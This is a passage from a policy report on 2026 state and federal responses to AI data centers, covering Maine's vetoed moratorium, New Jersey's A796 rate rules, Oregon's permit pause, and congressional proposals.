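Maine has only nine data centers, and the dispute there centered on one proposal. Developers wanted to spend $550 million on a data center at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay, a town about 60 miles north of Portland. The mill had a boiler explosion in 2020 and closed in 2023, when it made up about 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Maine governor's office. The project would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Governor Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction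 jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developer estimated up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce asked for an exemption. Mills pressed legislators to add one, but they refused. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption.

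Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Mills had asked for the exemption before the bill passed, which counts against that charge. But she also argued in her message that any data center in Maine would have to meet strict environmental standards. That is a reason to reject the whole moratorium, and it is hard to reconcile with her statement that a moratorium was appropriate.

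Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, objected that protecting one project could leave electricity customers and the environment unprotected everywhere else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. The state chamber of commerce had asked for the veto. Nearly all Democratic legislators had voted for the bill, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override Mills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and the veto held.

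Mills said she would create a study council by executive order. On the day of the veto, she also signed L.D. 713, which bars data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. Hochul has promised a similar step in New York.

The Jay project already had several permits, but it might not have qualified for an exemption from either of New York's pauses. The bill exempts only projects under construction, and the order exempts only those whose applications were complete. If a project in New York had the same local support, Hochul could sign the bill and exempt the project through a chapter amendment.

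### New Jersey's three laws

New Jersey chose to regulate costs without a pause. On July 7, a week before Hochul's order, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three laws on electricity prices. Only one of them, A796, regulates data centers, though Earthjustice presented all three as protection against the cost of AI data centers in a July 10 press release titled "Governor Hochul: Be Like Mikie!"

The other two limit what utilities can earn and build. Federal rules let a utility earn an extra half percentage point on its transmission investments if it joins a regional grid operator voluntarily. A2757 makes membership mandatory, so New Jersey's utilities lose the bonus. The largest, PSE&G, stands to lose about $40 million a year, according to Utility Dive.

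New Jersey's A5188 requires utilities to get state approval for transmission projects they plan outside the regional planning process. These projects cost $14.7 billion from 2008 to 2025 and made up 79 percent of what New Jersey customers paid for transmission, according to the governor's office. The state has 180 days to decide on each project, or 120 if the utility uses advanced equipment. The law could lower bills even if nobody built another data center. The governor's office estimates savings of more than $1 billion a year, but that figure includes savings from everything Sherrill's administration did in its first six months.

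New Jersey's A796 requires the state's Board of Public Utilities to set standards for serving large data centers, and requires each utility to create a separate rate class based on those standards. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026) gives the text as the Senate amended it on June 18. The bill differs from New York's on several points.

| | New Jersey's law | New York's bill |
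|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center | The board decides, but no higher than 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Guarantee against a failed project | Payment for 85 percent of the requested supply, normally for ten years, plus deposits or other security | The state may require one |
| Grid emergencies | Large data centers lose power before homes do | No rule |
| Higher market prices for power | No yearly charge, but data centers must offer some flexibility in demand | A yearly charge for the whole increase |
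| Deadline | Standards by July 2027, with utilities' proposals due within 180 days after that | Rates fully in effect by June 2030 |

Under the guarantee, a data center that requests a steady 100 MW, or 876,000 MWh a year, but uses only half of that would still have to pay for 744,600 MWh a year. This would give developers a good reason not to exaggerate their needs. Developers must also disclose similar requests to other utilities, in New Jersey or elsewhere, which would help planners spot projects that are in several queues at once.

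Utility Dive reports that the law applies to data centers above 50 MW and lets the state relax the guarantee for those that offer flexibility or bring their own power. But in the June 18 text, 50 MW is only the highest threshold the board can choose. In May, the Senate deleted the passage that would have let the state relax the guarantee.

New Jersey's law also lets a data center pay other customers to use less power when demand peaks. If a data center had to buy 100 MW of capacity, it could pay for home batteries and efficiency measures that cut its neighbors' peak demand by 40 MW, and then buy only roughly 60 MW. Utility Dive calls this arrangement the first of its kind. The arrangement avoids the difficult estimate that the New York bill's yearly price adjustment requires. But it protects other customers less if data centers raise prices anyway, since those customers would pay most of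 the increase.

The law also gives developers little to gain by rushing for approval, so the state does not have to stop issuing permits to prevent a rush. Data centers that a utility had agreed to serve before July 7 are exempt from the payment guarantee and the deposits, but only for the amount of power already approved. Projects approved while the board is still writing its standards will generally move to the new rates later.

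However, A796 deals only with electricity. It sets no rules on noise, farmland, cooling water or diesel exhaust, and New Jersey has not ordered a statewide environmental study like New York's. New Jersey's example therefore weakens the case for a freeze to protect electricity customers much more than the case for one to protect the environment.

The New Jersey Business & Industry Association opposed the new rates. Its president, Michele Siekerka, said that a tariff on an emerging industry was "not the answer" and doubted that data centers were the major cause of rising rates, according to the association's *Sherrill Signs Legislation Tackling Energy Costs, Data Center Power Demand*. But New Jersey buys its power through PJM, where the market monitor's estimates suggest that data centers are at least one major cause.

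In early December the board was five months into its year. New York's PSC could have new rates at about the same time, but no law requires it to. Sjclimate.news reports that Sherrill says many other states have asked about New Jersey's approach.

### Moratorium bills in other states

The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks legislation for state lawmakers, counted moratorium bills in six states in February, according to *VT Data Center Overview* (McWard, 2026). By March, MultiState had found 14 bills in 11 states, with proposed pauses ranging from three months in Illinois to four years in Vermont. The conference's count reached 15 states by July. The North Dakota memo lists only 14 of them, including New York and Maine, and the missing state may be Illinois.

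These bills have mostly failed. By July, legislators had rejected or dropped them in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin. The idea has spread to legislators in 15 states, but that count doesn't measure how close it is to becoming law.

Most of the other states' bills came before the one New York passed in June, so few can have copied it. New York's original moratorium bill, from February, was part of the first wave. The July order was more likely to influence other states, and AI advocates feared that it would embolden Democrats across the country, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Three weeks later, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and state lawmakers were still hesitant to follow New York, but cities and counties were passing moratoriums, and most states had at least one local moratorium by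 then.

In October a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to a headline in DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. A pause there would affect the industry far more than one in New York, because Virginia has many more data centers. Oregon seems to be the only state that has imposed a statewide pause since July.

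### Oregon's permit pause

In August, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek endorsed local moratoriums and said the state lacked the authority to impose one itself, according to her office. On September 8, during her reelection campaign, she stopped state agencies from acting on requests to use state land for data centers. She also told a rally that she wanted the legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026).

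On October 9, Oregon Gov. Kotek told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving air and water pollution permits for new data centers and expansions until July 2027. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (2026) calls this, in effect, a moratorium. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the industry criticized it.

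Like Hochul, Kotek told an environmental agency to hold permits without waiting for the legislature. The reasons she gave in September concerned Oregon's water, energy and land, though she may have had New York in mind. A developer could quote her August statement in court as an admission that she has no power to order a moratorium. Her lawyers could respond that pausing some permits is different from banning construction.

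The first threat of a lawsuit came from the city of Umatilla. In late October, five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the pause. Oregon law allows such declarations for financial loss. Umatilla has more than 20 data center projects running or under development, about a fifth of the state's industry, and the city manager warned that millions of dollars in tax revenue were at risk. In the resolution, the council asks Kotek to reconsider and authorizes the manager to pursue "administrative and judicial remedies". Heatmap found no earlier case of a local government threatening to sue over a statewide pause (*A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency*, 2026).

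Most New York towns do not depend on data centers in this way, so they have less to lose. The closest comparison to Umatilla is Genesee County's development agency, which hopes to earn large fees from Stream's project.

### States that regulate costs or court data centers

State legislatures have been much more willing to regulate data centers than to pause them. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data center measures that states adopted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back incentives, and twelve involved studies or data collection.

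Two of the states that rejected moratoriums passed rules on electricity costs instead. South Dakota requires data centers of 10 MW or more to repay all the costs of serving them, even if they later leave. Oklahoma requires separate rates and contracts of at least ten years for customers of 75 MW or more. Nebraska goes beyond electricity and makes data center owners sign community benefit agreements and pay to dismantle their sites.

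Republicans control all three of those legislatures, so several of the New York bill's permanent rules are less unusual than its freeze. South Dakota's threshold is half of New York's. The North Dakota memo lists no state with a yearly charge for higher market prices, so that charge would probably remain New York's most unusual rate rule.

West Virginia took the opposite approach in 2025 when it enacted H.B. 2014. According to NCSL's *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), the law created a program for "high impact" data centers and another for microgrids, which are small power systems that can run separately from the main grid. It also stops counties and cities from applying their own zoning and noise rules to projects the state has certified. Under such a law, a town board like Lansing's or Lysander's would have had almost no say. The law gives developers faster, more certain approval,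 but residents lose the local hearings and zoning votes that have slowed projects in New York.

Courting data centers is still more common than pausing them, and at least 38 states offer them tax incentives. KBIA (2026) reported in March that Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat like Hochul, said she opposed any effort to block their development. But Bernard found that about 11 percent of recent bills would create or increase incentives, down from 32 percent in an earlier review.

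### Whether the federal government could override a state pause

President Trump called Hochul's order a "terrible decision" the day after she signed it and told New York to reverse it immediately (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). He argued that it would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*), but Hochul kept the order in place.

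A president cannot cancel a state's permit rules with a social media post or an executive order. States have historically controlled land use and much of utility regulation. MultiState expects tension between states and the federal government to continue unless the federal government tries to take over some of that control. Congress could pass a law overriding state pauses but has not done so.

The closest federal attempt to block state data center laws came in 2025, when the House passed a ban on state and local regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The ban would have covered data center laws, according to the Center for American Progress Action. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a new federal law to override many state AI rules. The order said the proposed law should not override state laws on data center infrastructure,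 apart from general permitting reforms. Such a law would probably not override New York's pause.

A narrower House bill from Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, would limit federal lawsuits against data center permits. The Judiciary Committee postponed its first vote on the bill in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). The bill would protect permits that agencies had already granted, so it would do little for a developer still waiting for one.

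Other Republicans want to protect state and local control. Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which would bar the federal government from overriding state or local zoning, siting and permitting rules for data centers outside federal land. The House referred it to committee on August 20, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026). Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed a bill that would limit developers' lawsuits against towns that reject their projects and deny federal tax incentives to developers without a binding community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

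The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could affect New York sooner than Congress could. In early December it was probably still considering the plans for large loads that grid operators filed in November. New federal rules could speed up a data center's connection to the grid or change who pays for it. They would not provide the air or water permit that DEC was withholding, so a project with an approved grid connection could still be unable to open.

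Federal law may limit a pause in a few cases. Under the Clean Air Act, an agency has one year to decide on a complete permit application for certain large new sources of air pollution. Hochul's order exempts complete applications, but the bill does not. If a data center with its own gas plant submitted a complete application before Hochul signed the bill, DEC might have to choose between the federal deadline and the state freeze.

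### Proposals for a national moratorium

The national moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed on March 25 is much stricter than New York's. According to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*, it would stop upgrades as well as new construction and last until Congress passed several other laws, including one requiring reviews of AI products before release.

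In June, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium. The committee was voting that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to stop data centers' energy costs from falling on other customers. According to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, his call exposed new divisions over how far Congress should go, and senior senators disagreed about whether to act at all.

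A national pause would remove the business groups' main objection to New York's, because developers could not avoid it by moving to Ohio or Texas. It would also have to get past President Trump, who wants more data centers. The White House has relied on voluntary promises, and Trump said in this year's State of the Union address that technology companies had agreed to pay for their own energy, according to E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*.

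Bernard found that by late August, Congress had passed none of the 43 data center bills its members had introduced. None appears to have become law since, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.
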